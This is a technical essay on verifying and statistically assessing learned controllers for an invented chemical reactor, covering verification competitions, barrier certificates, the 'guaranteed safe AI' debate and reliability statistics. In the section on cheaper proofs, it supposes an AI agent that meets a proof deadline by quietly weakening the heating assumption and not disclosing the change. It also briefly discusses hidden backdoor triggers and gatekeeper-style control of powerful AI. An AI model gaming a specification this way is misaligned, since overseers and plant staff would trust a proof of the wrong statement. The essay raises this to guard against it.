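Each task in that competition consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The main track had 24 sets of tasks in 2026, up from the 16 reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, proved the property or found a counterexample in 3,164 of 3,373 tasks.

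The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The winner proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but settled only 38 of 60 tasks on a group of image classifiers that the proposer had selected to include hard cases. Networks for control are usually far smaller, and the best tools did well on them:

| Task set | What the tools checked | Size | Best result |
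|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Ten properties of the turning advice | 300 neurons, 5 inputs | All 186 settled |
| Power flow | Whether predicted grid settings come close enough to meeting physical and operating limits | 4,000 to 680,000 parameters, 22 to 402 inputs | 68 of 69 settled |
| Drone stability | Whether a controlled drone settles down | 275 parameters, 6 inputs | All 80 settled |
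| Safety certificates | Whether a trained certificate is valid for a control task | 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, 2 to 6 inputs | All 12 settled |

Verification has become much faster, as the collision-avoidance networks show. When researchers first verified them, a single property took anywhere from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools proved or disproved every property within a limit of 116 seconds each.

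The power-flow networks, which come closest to infrastructure, take the demand for electricity and predict a good way to run the grid. The tools checked how badly the prediction could violate limits on voltage, line flow, generator output and power balance. The winning tool proved 62 properties and found counterexamples to six. This is good evidence that the tools can handle networks of this kind, but weak evidence about any grid, because the proposers chose the tolerances partly so that a simple search would not easily find a counterexample. An operator would choose them by what the equipment can withstand. The tasks also cover only single predictions, with no feedback from the grid.

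Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one wrong answer or reported a violation without a valid counterexample. A new tool with a late bug accounted for 955 of these cases, and the winning tool for one. The organisers can usually detect a false proof only when another tool finds a counterexample. In one set of vision tasks, the proposers had removed most of those with known counterexamples. One tool reported proofs for all 200 remaining tasks, while the next best reported proofs for 123. The first tool may be better at such tasks, but the scores are not enough to establish this. For a plant, an assessor should want two independently written tools to agree, or a proof that a small separate program can check. Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

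Rounding causes another, smaller gap, because many verifiers reason about exact numbers while the computer that runs the network rounds them. The competition separately classifies counterexamples that work only with an allowed error of up to 0.0001 in the network's output. Errors of that size would not matter in the reactor if engineers proved a limit of 364.9 K instead of 365 K.

### From one output to a running plant

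A property of the network alone is weak evidence of how the reactor will behave, because each cooling setting changes the temperature, which is the network's next input. To account for this loop, a verifier computes the reachable set after k steps, which contains every state the plant could be in by then, for any permitted start and any disturbance. Computing this set exactly is usually impossible, so tools compute a somewhat larger set that includes it and check that the larger set contains no forbidden state.

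Suppose Rising takes over at a temperature between 359 K and 360 K, with the valve already at the setting the network asks for. Interval bounds quickly become useless:

| Time | True highest temperature | Highest temperature by interval bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 360 K | 360 K |
| 10 seconds | 360.5 K | 360.6 K |
| 30 seconds | 361.4 K | 362.0 K |
| 50 seconds | 362.0 K | 363.6 K |
| 70 seconds | 362.6 K | 365.5 K |

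The intervals combine the hottest possible tank with the cooling the coldest possible tank would get. A better method keeps the temperature as a variable in the formula. Between 355 K and 365 K, the next temperature is T + h − 0.1·(T − 355), which simplifies to 0.9T + 35.5 + h and gives the true values.

Tools for closed loops use more elaborate versions of this idea. Sasaki and colleagues report how four of them did on 12 standard problems, including cars, drones, pendulums and a spacecraft but no process plant, reactor or grid. No controller had more than about a thousand neurons. Most proofs took seconds, though the harder problems show where the difficulty lies:

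- **A drone with 12 state variables, over 50 control steps.** One tool needed 33 seconds. Another needed 58 minutes and had to divide the starting states into 1,024 groups. A third could not prove the property.
- **A pole balanced on a cart, with 500 control steps in ten seconds.** Only one tool succeeded, after shrinking the range of starting states to 40% of the intended width in every dimension.
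- **A spacecraft docking with another.** No tool proved the property, although simulations looked safe.

The reactor has only two state variables, so it would be easy by comparison. A refinery unit with dozens of state variables would be well beyond these examples.

The time a proof covers matters as much as the size. Under full heating from 360 K, Flat warms the tank by 0.5 K per step, so the tank reaches 365 K after 100 seconds and passes the limit ten seconds later. A reachable-set proof covering only the first 100 seconds would be correct but would make Flat look safe. The reactor's controller makes 8,640 decisions a day, so following the sets step by step is impractical unless they stop growing. If every state in a set leads back into the same set, the proof holds for all later times.

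Small details of the plant model can also reverse the result. For one pendulum, three tools proved that the controller met its requirement when it updated its output every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, which treats controllers as acting continuously, found that the same controller violated it. Each result was correct for its own model. Engineers who modelled the reactor with continuous readings would similarly leave out the ten-second wait between readings.

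Developers can train a controller in a way that makes it easier to verify. Two controllers of the same size were trained for the same simulated robot task, one with ordinary reinforcement learning and the other on whole sets of states instead of single points. The same tool took 412 seconds to verify the conventionally trained controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the set-trained one. A developer who knows that an assessor will ask for a proof should therefore plan for it before training starts.

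### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate proves safety for all time without following the plant step by step. Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie introduced the method in 2004. It needs a function B of the plant's state that meets three conditions:

1. B is zero or negative in every permitted starting state.
2. B is positive in every forbidden state.
3. From any state where B is zero or negative, the next step leads to another such state, whatever the disturbance.

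A plant that starts in a state where B ≤ 0 then stays in such states and never enters a forbidden one. These states form an invariant set, as in the previous section, but a filter there needed only some safe action to exist, whereas here the controller's own action must be safe.

For Rising, B = T − 365 works. Let the permitted starts be temperatures up to 360 K, with the valve at the network's setting. The first two conditions hold at once. For the third, take any temperature between 355 K and 365 K. With full heating, the next temperature is 0.9T + 36.5, so

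B(next) = 0.9T + 36.5 − 365 = 0.9·(T − 365) = 0.9·B(now)

which is zero or negative whenever B is now. Less heating only lowers it. Below 355 K, one step can't take the tank past 356 K. The valve's limited speed causes no trouble either. The temperature changes by at most 1 K per step, so the network's setting changes by at most 0.1 K, and the valve can manage 0.25 K. Rising therefore never exceeds 365 K in this model.

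The first condition excludes a handover at 364 K with the cooling off. In such a handover, the valve would lag behind the network's commands and the tank would peak at 365.5 K. Operators would need to know about this restriction before switching the controller on.

Flat fails the third condition. At 365 K with full heating, its 0.5 K of cooling lets the tank reach 365.5 K. A verifier would return that state as a counterexample, so the developers would learn of the fault before start-up. No other choice of B could prove Flat safe, because Flat breaks the limit.

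If the engineers had instead taken the maximum heating from the plant's records, where it never exceeded 0.5 K per step, Flat would meet all three conditions with the same B. The verifier would report a valid proof, but the first batch with stronger heating would overheat. The proof would miss the same fault as the tests because both relied on the same data.

Researchers can rarely find B by hand for a complicated plant, so they often train a second network to serve as B and check it with a verifier. The safety-certificate tasks of Ladner and colleagues take this approach, and each combines the certificate, the controller and the plant's equations in one network. Three tools settled all 12 tasks and found six certificates valid and six invalid, which shows that training alone does not guarantee a valid certificate.

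The drone-stability tasks use a Lyapunov function, which is related to a barrier certificate and must keep decreasing in value as the plant settles. Two tools proved stability in 68 of these tasks and refuted it in 12. The tasks modelled the drone as a small network trained to approximate a drone's equations of motion. Applying the proofs to the original equations would require allowing for the approximation error, and applying them to a real drone would also require allowing for how it differs from the equations.

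### The "guaranteed safe AI" proposal

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this approach to AI in general, including systems far more capable than a valve controller. Their proposal has three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces an auditable proof certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. These components correspond to M, P and the procedure that establishes C, M ⊨ P in the first section.

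Under this definition, the specification should encode the risks that society is willing to accept, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification. The guarantee can be a strict proof, an upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a bound that becomes reliable as computing time increases. It applies to the AI together with the hardware and software around it, so it could also cover a plant's safety trip.

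Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing cannot replace such guarantees for critical systems, because testers may miss a failure and someone could plant a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to detect. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory later cut the rate to under 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports modelling in general more than it supports formal proof, because few bridge engineers proved theorems about their bridges. They also had better steel, inspections and generous safety margins.

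The hypothetical reactor nearly meets the definition. Its world model is the heating equation with its ranges, its specification is the 365 K limit, and its barrier certificate is a proof that anyone can check. It falls short because the world model is incomplete, as it leaves out unreacted feed.

### Does the difficulty only move?

Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that proofs are about symbols, while the threats that matter are physical. He argued that chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules for predicting what an action will do, and that even if they did, nobody could measure the starting state of the world well enough to apply them. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, made the related objection that a proof moves the hard part of the problem into the model and the specification rather than removing it.

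Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, replied to Dickson, accepting many of his points but drawing a different conclusion. He argued that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones that can be verified. Physicists know the laws that govern everyday matter, and each branch of engineering has its own formal models and rules for safe design. An untrusted AI could then propose a design together with a proof, and a simple trusted program could check the proof before anyone used the design.

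For a plant, the reply about design is the most convincing, because engineers decide what the reactor's controller can read and move, and they can choose a small network over a large one. The appeal to fundamental physics helps much less. Engineers measure how fast deposits build up in a cooling jacket rather than calculating it from particle physics, and the measurements can be out of date or come from too narrow a range of conditions.

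Dickson's point about starting conditions also applies to plants. The danger in the batch explosion described in the first section came from unreacted feed, which a thermometer does not measure. That batch would have met the starting condition of a proof that assumed only "temperature below 360 K".

So even for one tank, the hard part becomes getting the model right. The proof is still worthwhile there because the model is short enough for a chemist to dispute, it can be continually checked against the plant's log, and the safety trip doesn't depend on it. The specification is less of a problem, since people agree that the tank must not burst.

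The objections are much stronger for open-ended systems. A participant in the same debate pointed out that engineers could prove a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. To prove that the program never sends a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in an old database server, they would need a model of every server it might contact, including bugs that nobody has found. Proving similar properties of an agent that can browse the internet or order chemicals would require a world model of that kind. The agent's operators would also have no equivalent of the trip, because no single measurement shows that its requests have become dangerous.

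A proof in a plant model can be useful for some learned systems in a plant and not for others. If a language model can only choose a purity target between two fixed values, a useful proof can cover every target in that range, however the language model chooses. But no model of the tank covers the consequences of emails to the maintenance team, if the language model can send those too.

### ARIA's change of direction

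The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder of ambitious research, began testing the idea in practice in 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. Dalrymple was at the agency at the time. The programme's original aim was to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical settings with mathematical guarantees. It was also meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

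In May 2026 the programme published a new thesis. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann gives two reasons for the change. AI had advanced faster than expected, so the programme moved £18 million from fine-tuning machine-learning models to building tools for modelling and proof. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme turned to making society more resilient instead.

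Its first area of application is now cybersecurity. Ammann points to an earlier American military research programme in which verified software, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, one of them a crewed helicopter. Such proofs have been expensive because the effort grows steeply with the size of the software, and AI could reduce the cost. Software is also a sensible place to start because, as the critics would accept, a program's behaviour on a processor can be modelled far more exactly than a reactor's, so less of the difficulty shifts to making the model accurate.

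Plants would benefit from that work too. A verified kernel could keep the learned controller's software from interfering with the safety filter on the same computer. Engineers could also prove that the filter's code correctly implements its formula, which was only assumed for the filters in the previous section.

The energy applications are further off. Ammann lists balancing the electricity grid among uses that could be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year, but reports no results from energy projects. It may not be possible to prove by conventional means that a network controlling a grid is stable, and the thesis favours trained certificates, which are hard to find but much easier to check. It also describes what is essentially the Simplex arrangement, with one guarantee for the whole combination. The programme is due to end in late 2027, so it has about a year left to produce such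 a system for energy.

Ammann writes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people need to examine those most carefully. Hatfield-Dodds made a similar point as an objection. The point is more persuasive coming from Ammann, who directs the programme and co-wrote the 2024 proposal. The two sides still disagree about how much good tools can help people get the specifications and assumptions right.

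### What cheaper proofs change

AI has already reduced the work needed to build verifiers. Two people at Stony Brook University had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, write a verifier called Vibecheck over two months. It came second in the 2026 competition, with 2,279 points to the winner's 2,344 and no wrong answers on record. An older verifier from the same group, nnenum, came eleventh. But a clean record in a competition can't show that every proof was right, so independent checking becomes more important as AI writes more verifiers.

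Cheap proofs would let engineers ask many more questions about the same controller. By hand, they might verify Rising once, for a clean cooling jacket. Software could repeat the proof overnight for every degree of fouling and then report where it stops working. If the jacket delivers a fraction q of its setting, full heating brings the tank towards

355 + 10/q

but never past it. The operating limit of 365 K therefore holds only with a perfectly clean jacket. The temperature stays at or below the 370 K trip setting as long as the jacket delivers at least two-thirds of what the network asks for. Maintenance staff can use that figure directly, since it gives them a point at which they must clean the jacket or switch the controller off. Engineers could also add the second reactor or the unreacted feed to the model, if the main reason for leaving them out was the work of redoing the proof. And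 they could verify each retrained network before it replaced the old one.

No amount of computing can establish that the heating never exceeds 1 K per step, or that someone remembered to write a rule about feeding a cold tank. When proofs are easy to produce, a valid proof of the wrong statement could become more likely. An agent that has to deliver a finished proof for Flat can do so by lowering the assumed maximum heating to 0.5 K, and the proof checker will accept the result. When researchers shrank the starting range for the balanced pole, they reported it, but an agent might not disclose such a change.

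A plant can guard against this by keeping the statement separate from the proof. For the reactor, the statement would fit on half a page and contain the heating equation, the ranges for heating and cooling, the permitted starting states and the 365 K limit. An engineer and a chemist should write and approve it, and the agents should be able to change only the proof. An assessor then has to read only the statement, however long the proof is.

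The assessor also needs to know that the proof is about the network running in the plant, not an earlier version. Ammann treats this as an open problem when proofs pass between organisations, especially if one of them wants to keep its design secret. Within a single plant, the remedy is simple. The verifier records a digital fingerprint of the network file, and the control computer rejects any file with a different fingerprint. The cooling jacket has no comparable check, so a technician still has to measure how much cooling it delivers.

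## What testing and operating hours can show

A proof in a plant model holds only while the plant stays within the model's ranges, and no proof can establish how often a real plant leaves them. To find that out, engineers have to run the controller and count what goes wrong. Although counting takes a long time, it suits a system without a specification because people can see that a tank has overheated without understanding the network.

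### Three divided by the hours

Let a failure be any occasion when the learned controller lets the invented reactor reach its trip temperature. If failures occur at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of running for t hours without one is e^(−λt). Setting that probability to 5% and solving for λ gives

λ = −ln(0.05) / t ≈ 3/t

After t hours without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 3/t.

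| Claim: no more than | Failure-free running needed |
|---|---|
| One failure per year | 3 years |
| One per 100,000 hours | 300,000 hours, or 34 years |
| One per million hours | 340 years |
| One per billion hours | 340,000 years |

One failure per 100,000 hours is about one every eleven years, close to the one every ten years that the protection-layer calculation assumed for the conventional controller. The reactor's owner would therefore need 34 years without a failure to show that the learned controller is about as good as the one it replaces. Four years without a failure, as at Yokkaichi, would support an upper limit of 0.75 failures a year, and only if the same version of the controller had run throughout.

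Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, explain that the 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, the chance of a failure-free run this long would be at most 5%. It does not mean that the controller has a 95% probability of being good enough. Flat, which fails about once in five years, has a 55% chance of passing a three-year test. Passing would support the claim that it fails at most once a year, which is true. Its chance of passing the 34-year test is about one in a thousand.

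One failure during the run raises the 3 in the formula to 4.7, which lengthens the run from 34 years to 54. Running the same network in twenty reactors cuts the 34 years to about 20 months, but only if the reactors meet their difficult conditions at different times. Twenty reactors provide little more evidence than one if a single supplier sends the same rich feed to all of them.

### Two arguments from 1993

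In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA worked out what such limits mean for aircraft. Their example was a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is 10 billion hours, or more than a million years. Even 10,000 copies running side by side would take 114 years on average to produce one failure.

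They also considered fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. For one program, the trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli found one exception, a system that receives inputs slowly but that testers can run quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system with one input a day needs 1.3 years of testing, compared with 1.14 million years for a system with ten inputs a second. They set this case aside because aircraft controls don't fit it, but a chemical reactor comes much closer.

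Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which start from a prior belief and update it with evidence. For an observer with no prior knowledge, the chance that a system with t₀ clean hours will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Judged on its operating record alone, a system that has run for some time without failure has an even chance of running that long again without failure. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours therefore require a billion failure-free hours of observation. Someone who can test for only a thousand hours, and wants even odds of a million, must more or less believe the claim before testing begins.

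Very low failure-rate targets can make sense. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a rate of one failure per billion flying hours still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing most strongly for the highest reliability targets, where it is least feasible. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard highly recommends it for validating software at SIL 4, yet recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to show this way. For a function in frequent use, SIL 4 begins at one dangerous failure per 100 million hours, which would take 34,000 years of failure-free operation to demonstrate.

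In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini argue that engineers can support a claim at a particular level of confidence, and that the feasible combinations of claim and confidence differ between systems. They reject later readings of the 1993 paper that credit it with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands.

### Adding what engineers already know

Engineers usually have some evidence about a controller before it runs, such as a proof, a simulation or a record of similar systems. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody has evidence that detailed. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only one or two statements that engineers can defend. It then gives the least favourable answer that any prior distribution consistent with those statements could produce.

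Suppose the owner wants to claim at most one failure per 100,000 hours (p = 10⁻⁵ per hour) with 95% confidence. Before start-up, the engineers are 90% confident that the rate is no higher than one per million hours (ε = 10⁻⁶). Zhao and colleagues prove that the worst prior for a failure-free run puts all the probability at two points. Here, 90% sits exactly at ε and 10% just above p. With θ for the 90%, Bayes' rule gives the confidence after t clean hours as

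θ·e^(−εt) / [θ·e^(−εt) + (1 − θ)·e^(−pt)]

Setting this to 0.95 and solving for t gives

t = ln[0.95(1 − θ) / 0.05θ] / (p − ε) = ln(2.11) / 0.000009 ≈ 83,000 hours

or 9.5 years instead of 34. The saving depends heavily on the prior confidence:

| Confidence beforehand that the rate is at most 10⁻⁶ | Clean running needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 65 years |
| 50% | 37 years |
| 90% | 9.5 years |
| 95% | None |

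The last row shows how much of the final confidence can come from the prior. A rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour means one failure in 114 years on average. For Rising, engineers could cite the barrier certificate, but it assumes a clean jacket and heating of at most 1 K per step. It would be hard to justify being 90% sure that both conditions will hold for a century. However long the run, this prior gives no support for a rate below ε.

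Zhao and colleagues use driverless cars as their example. By the classical method, showing that the cars are as safe as human drivers takes 275 million miles without a death. It takes 69 million if engineers start out 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer, and 476 million if they start out 10% confident. Zhao and colleagues suggest that strong prior confidence could come from simple safety subsystems that engineers verify conventionally. For the reactor, this suggests making the claim about the controller and its programmed override together, because the engineers have much better grounds for trusting the pair than the controller alone.

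A prior that looks neutral can be optimistic. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider software that must have a 99% chance of handling its next 46 demands. If every failure probability is assumed equally likely before testing, 4,602 tests without a failure are enough. When they keep only three coarse statements from that prior and assume the worst about the rest, the number rises to between 39,000 and 47,000. If one test fails, the required total is 9,229 with the full prior and between 52,000 and 63,000 with the three statements. For some sets of prior statements, no amount of further testing can restore the claim after a single failure.

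### Simulated hours

The reactor fits Butler and Finelli's exception. Its controller makes a decision every ten seconds, and its plant model is one line long. If a computer takes ten microseconds per step, it can simulate 34 years in 18 minutes and 340,000 years in about four months.

More complicated simulators are slower, and seeing one failure is not enough to estimate a rate. *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations* (2026) gives the relative error of plain simulation as roughly 1/√(nθ), where n is the number of runs and θ is now the probability of failure in each. Reducing the error to 10% therefore takes about 100 failures. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports that a learned controller on Go2, a four-legged robot, failed in about 0.036% of simulated runs. At that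 rate, one failure takes about 2,800 runs on average, and 100 failures take about 280,000. The same paper considers a budget of 50 trials on the real robot. If the real failure rate matched the simulated one, there would be a 98% chance of seeing no failures in those trials.

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur, then giving each failure less weight to compensate. The weight is the condition's real frequency divided by its frequency in the simulation. Suppose strong heating occurs in one week out of 260, and Flat fails in every such week. Engineers simulate 100 weeks, half of them with strong heating, and see 50 failures. Each failure counts as

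(1/260) / (1/2) = 1/130

so the estimate is 50/130 failures in 100 weeks, which is the correct one in 260. Plain simulation would have taken about 13,000 weeks to produce 50 failures.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, compared their method for estimating rare-event probabilities with plain simulation, using learned agents that choose their actions partly at random. They tested models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters on more than 300 rare events, some with a probability of one in a billion, and had separate estimates of the true probabilities to check against. In the settings that were easiest to verify, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain simulation for events rarer than one in ten million, allowing for computing time. But the only randomness they studied was in the agent's own choices.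 In a plant, the feed, the weather and the equipment vary too, and nobody can supply reference probabilities for those.

Importance sampling can also miss a kind of failure entirely. If the engineers favour strong heating but the controller also fails when the jacket is fouled, they will simulate few fouled jackets. Their estimate will probably be too low but look precise. *Learned Control Variates* warns that when a trained model chooses the conditions, somebody has to certify that its choices cover the rare failures. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) partly remedies the problem by drawing some of the runs from ordinary conditions. If a tenth of the runs are drawn this way, no failure can have a weight above ten, so one unexpected failure can't overwhelm the estimate.

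None of this corrects for an inaccurate simulator. Suppose the simulator never lets heating exceed 0.5 K per step, because it never did in the plant's records. Flat would then run for three billion simulated hours without a failure, and the formula would give an upper limit of one failure per billion hours. In the plant, Flat fails more than 20,000 times as often as that limit. Littlewood and Strigini similarly wrote in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, but that doubts about the test set-up and its method of judging results then limit the confidence in any claim.

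Engineers can limit this error by splitting the failure rate in two:

total rate ≤ rate inside the simulated conditions + rate at which the plant leaves them

Simulation can make the first term very small. The second has to come from plant data, which can include records from before the learned controller was installed, since these also show how strongly the reaction has heated the tank. If ten years of records contain no heating above 1 K per step, such heating may still occur up to 0.3 times a year. Thirty years of such records would lower that limit to 0.1, and some plants have run that long. The older records apply only if the learned controller keeps the tank no hotter than the old controller did, since real reactions speed up as they get hotter.

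### When earlier hours stop counting

The 3/t formula assumes one unchanging controller in stable conditions. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a reliability figure applies to a product in a particular environment, and in 1993 they knew of no way to convert a figure from one environment to another.

Conservative Bayesian inference now offers a partial way to reuse operating evidence after conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a driverless car that has driven safely through the winter and now faces the summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. In a numerical example, 1,000 safe winter scenarios replaced only about 120 summer ones, and adding more winter driving helped less and less. For the reactor, summer is the harder season because the cooling water is warmer. An assessor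 there could not assume that summer is no worse, so safe winter operation would count for even less.

The assumption of a constant rate also fails as equipment ages, but more slowly. If deposits are building up in a jacket, a year when it was clean provides little evidence about the following year, and an average over both years would hide the trend.

Retraining is a more abrupt change. Suppose the first version of the reactor's controller has run for the 9.5 clean years in the worked case, and its developers then retrain it. Under Zhao and colleagues' method, the further operation required depends on how confident the assessor is that the new version is no worse than the old. With the same figures as before, the new version needs another 2.8 clean years at 99% confidence and 25 at 80%. The 25 years is much longer than the original needed because the 90% prior applied to the old network,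 and for the new one the assessor has only the weaker belief that it is no worse.

Two networks trained on the same data can differ as much as Rising and Flat, so 99% would be hard to justify without new proofs or tests. If the developers retrain the controller every year and each version must rely on its own record, the limit never falls below three failures a year.

Counting decisions can also overstate the evidence when nothing has changed. The reactor's controller makes about three million decisions a year, but they are not independent tests. If new feed arrives once a month, a year of operation covers only twelve deliveries. After twelve months without a failure, the chance that the next delivery causes one could still be as high as 22%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that, in the worst case, ignoring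 even slight correlations between failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

Records that lack detail cause a similar problem. Salako and Muhammad (2026) show in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that logs that record failures but not their type can support claims that are too optimistic, even when the assessor tries to be cautious. A log for a detector of unreacted feed, for example, might count false alarms and missed warnings together as errors, although only a missed warning can let a batch explode.

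An intervention hides what would have happened without it. If an operator switches the controller off at 363 K, the log shows no failure, although the controller might have been about to cause one. Engineers have to replay such moments in a simulator, so the failure count depends partly on the simulator.

### The regulators' statement

In their 2024 paper, CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC said that nobody can yet calculate how likely an AI component is to fail. They argued that most AI systems are so complex that testing alone can't provide significant assurance of safety. Many also adapt to new data, so earlier confirmation of their performance can quickly become out of date. The regulators concluded that confidence may have to come from the design of the surrounding system.

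Taken literally, the statement is too strong. Dividing three by the clean hours is a method, and it works as well for a frozen neural network as for a relay. The statement is much more convincing about the very low figures that nuclear plants need, and about systems that have not yet run. Researchers do offer numbers for those cases, but each number relies on assumptions that someone has to defend:

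| Method | What its number assumes |
|---|---|
| Counting clean hours | An unchanged controller, stable conditions, independent failures |
| Conservative Bayesian inference | The same, plus a justified prior confidence |
| Importance sampling | A simulator that includes every important way to fail, with realistic frequencies |

Later British work has mostly concerned other uses of AI. In May 2026, ONR (2026) announced the findings of a seven-month project on computer vision and data classification. The resulting report, *Regulatory sandboxing*, states that it is not a formal regulatory position. Operations Engineer reported advice that, where the consequences could be significant, users should set the AI component's probability of failure to 1 until suitable techniques exist, and introduce such systems in phases. For the reactor, assuming failure means relying on protection that is good enough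 at any demand rate.

The accuracy figures that AI developers usually report don't fill the gap. Bye contrasts the 94% accuracy that an AI engineer might quote with the failure rates relevant to nuclear process control, which are around one in a million. A 6% error rate is 60,000 times higher. If 6% of the reactor controller's settings were wrong, it would make about 520 errors a day, though most might be harmless.

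Bye does not give a unit for the one-in-a-million figure. It would allow one error every four months if it is per decision, but one every 114 years if it is per hour of operation. A thousand test questions are enough to measure an accuracy of 94% to within about 1.5 percentage points, but supporting a claim of one failure in a million takes about three million independent tests without a failure.

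### Choosing a claim the hours can support

Engineers often begin with the failure rate they would like and then look for evidence. It is safer to begin with the hours they have:

1. Define the failure and its unit. For the reactor, it is an occasion when the controller would take the tank to 370 K if nothing stopped it, counted per year. If the programmed override steps in first, engineers replay the event to see whether it counts.
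2. Count only the hours that the current version has run in conditions like those ahead. Hours from an earlier version count only through an explicit calculation, such as the one for retraining.
3. Calculate the limit from the number of failures. It is 3/t with none, 4.7/t with one and 6.3/t with two.
4. Put that limit into the protection-layer calculation. With its override, trip and relief system, the reactor meets its target at one demand a year, which takes three clean years to support. If the trip fails on only 1 demand in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100, the target allows ten demands a year, and about four clean months are enough.
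5. Use simulation to support a lower rate only inside the conditions it covers, and add the rate at which the plant's records allow it to leave them.
6. Decide before start-up which changes restart the count. A failure should stay in the record after a repair. Salako and Muhammad cite a 1997 result by Littlewood and David Wright that it is more conservative to keep the failure and assume the repair changed nothing than to start again from zero.

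The reactor has no clean hours on its first day, so step 3 gives no limit. The owner can begin by using the controller as an adviser, or by fitting a trip reliable enough for frequent demands, and extend the controller's authority as clean hours accumulate. Salako and Muhammad describe how Peter Bishop and colleagues formalised this for driverless cars, tying each stage of deployment to a conservative prediction for a limited period ahead. Predictions for short periods need much less evidence. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a controller with one clean year has a 92% chance of another clean month, but only a 9% chance of ten more clean years.

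## Making the safety case and keeping it valid after start-up

When the reactor starts, its learned controller has no record of failure-free operation, its proof covers only a model of the plant, and the list of hazards may have gaps. Someone still has to decide whether the controller may run. In many high-hazard industries, the owner has to persuade that person with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

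*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety case as made up of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as "the trip fails on at most 1 demand in 100". Evidence, such as ten years of trip tests, establishes facts. The argument is the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim, in this example that the trip still works as it did during those tests.

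That argument is so ordinary for a trip that people might not write it down, but it can easily be false for a learned controller, because a retrained network may behave differently from the one that produced the evidence. Lee and colleagues add that a system built on another company's language model can change without notice, and its safety case would then describe a version that is no longer running.

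### Six stages from the University of York

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, set out a method called AMLAS. Each of its six stages produces documents and fills in a template for part of the argument. Their running example is a network that finds stop signs in a car's camera images, but the reactor's controller could go through the same stages.

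In stage 1, engineers set the scope by working out what the whole system's goals require of the learned part. The car needs room to brake, so its network must detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it. The reactor's owner might allow ten demands a year, where a demand is an occasion when the controller would take the tank to 370 K if nothing stopped it.

Stage 2 turns this into requirements that developers can measure, including one for performance and one for robustness. The stop-sign network must score at least 0.90 on a standard accuracy measure, and keep that score in specified amounts of rain, fog, glare and damage to the sign. For the reactor, a suitable requirement is that the controller alone never takes the tank past 370 K whenever heating is at most 1 K per step and the cooling jacket delivers at least two-thirds of its setting. Somebody then has to justify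 the claim that a controller meeting this requirement will make no more than ten demands a year, which depends on how often the plant leaves those ranges.

In stage 3 the developers write requirements for the data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The car's images came from Germany, so the team removed signs that British roads don't use. They also made synthetic images because they had too few with heavy rain. Flat, the invented controller that stops adding cooling above 360 K, would fail at this stage, before anyone tested it, because its data contain no heating above 0.5 K per step and the requirement goes up to 1 K.

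In stage 4, the developers train candidate networks and test them on data they have set aside. They log each decision, including why they chose one candidate over the others. In stage 5, people who did not develop the network verify it using data the developers have never seen. Those data should contain more than the usual share of difficult cases. Stage 5 also includes formal proofs, such as the barrier certificate for Rising, the invented controller that keeps increasing the cooling.

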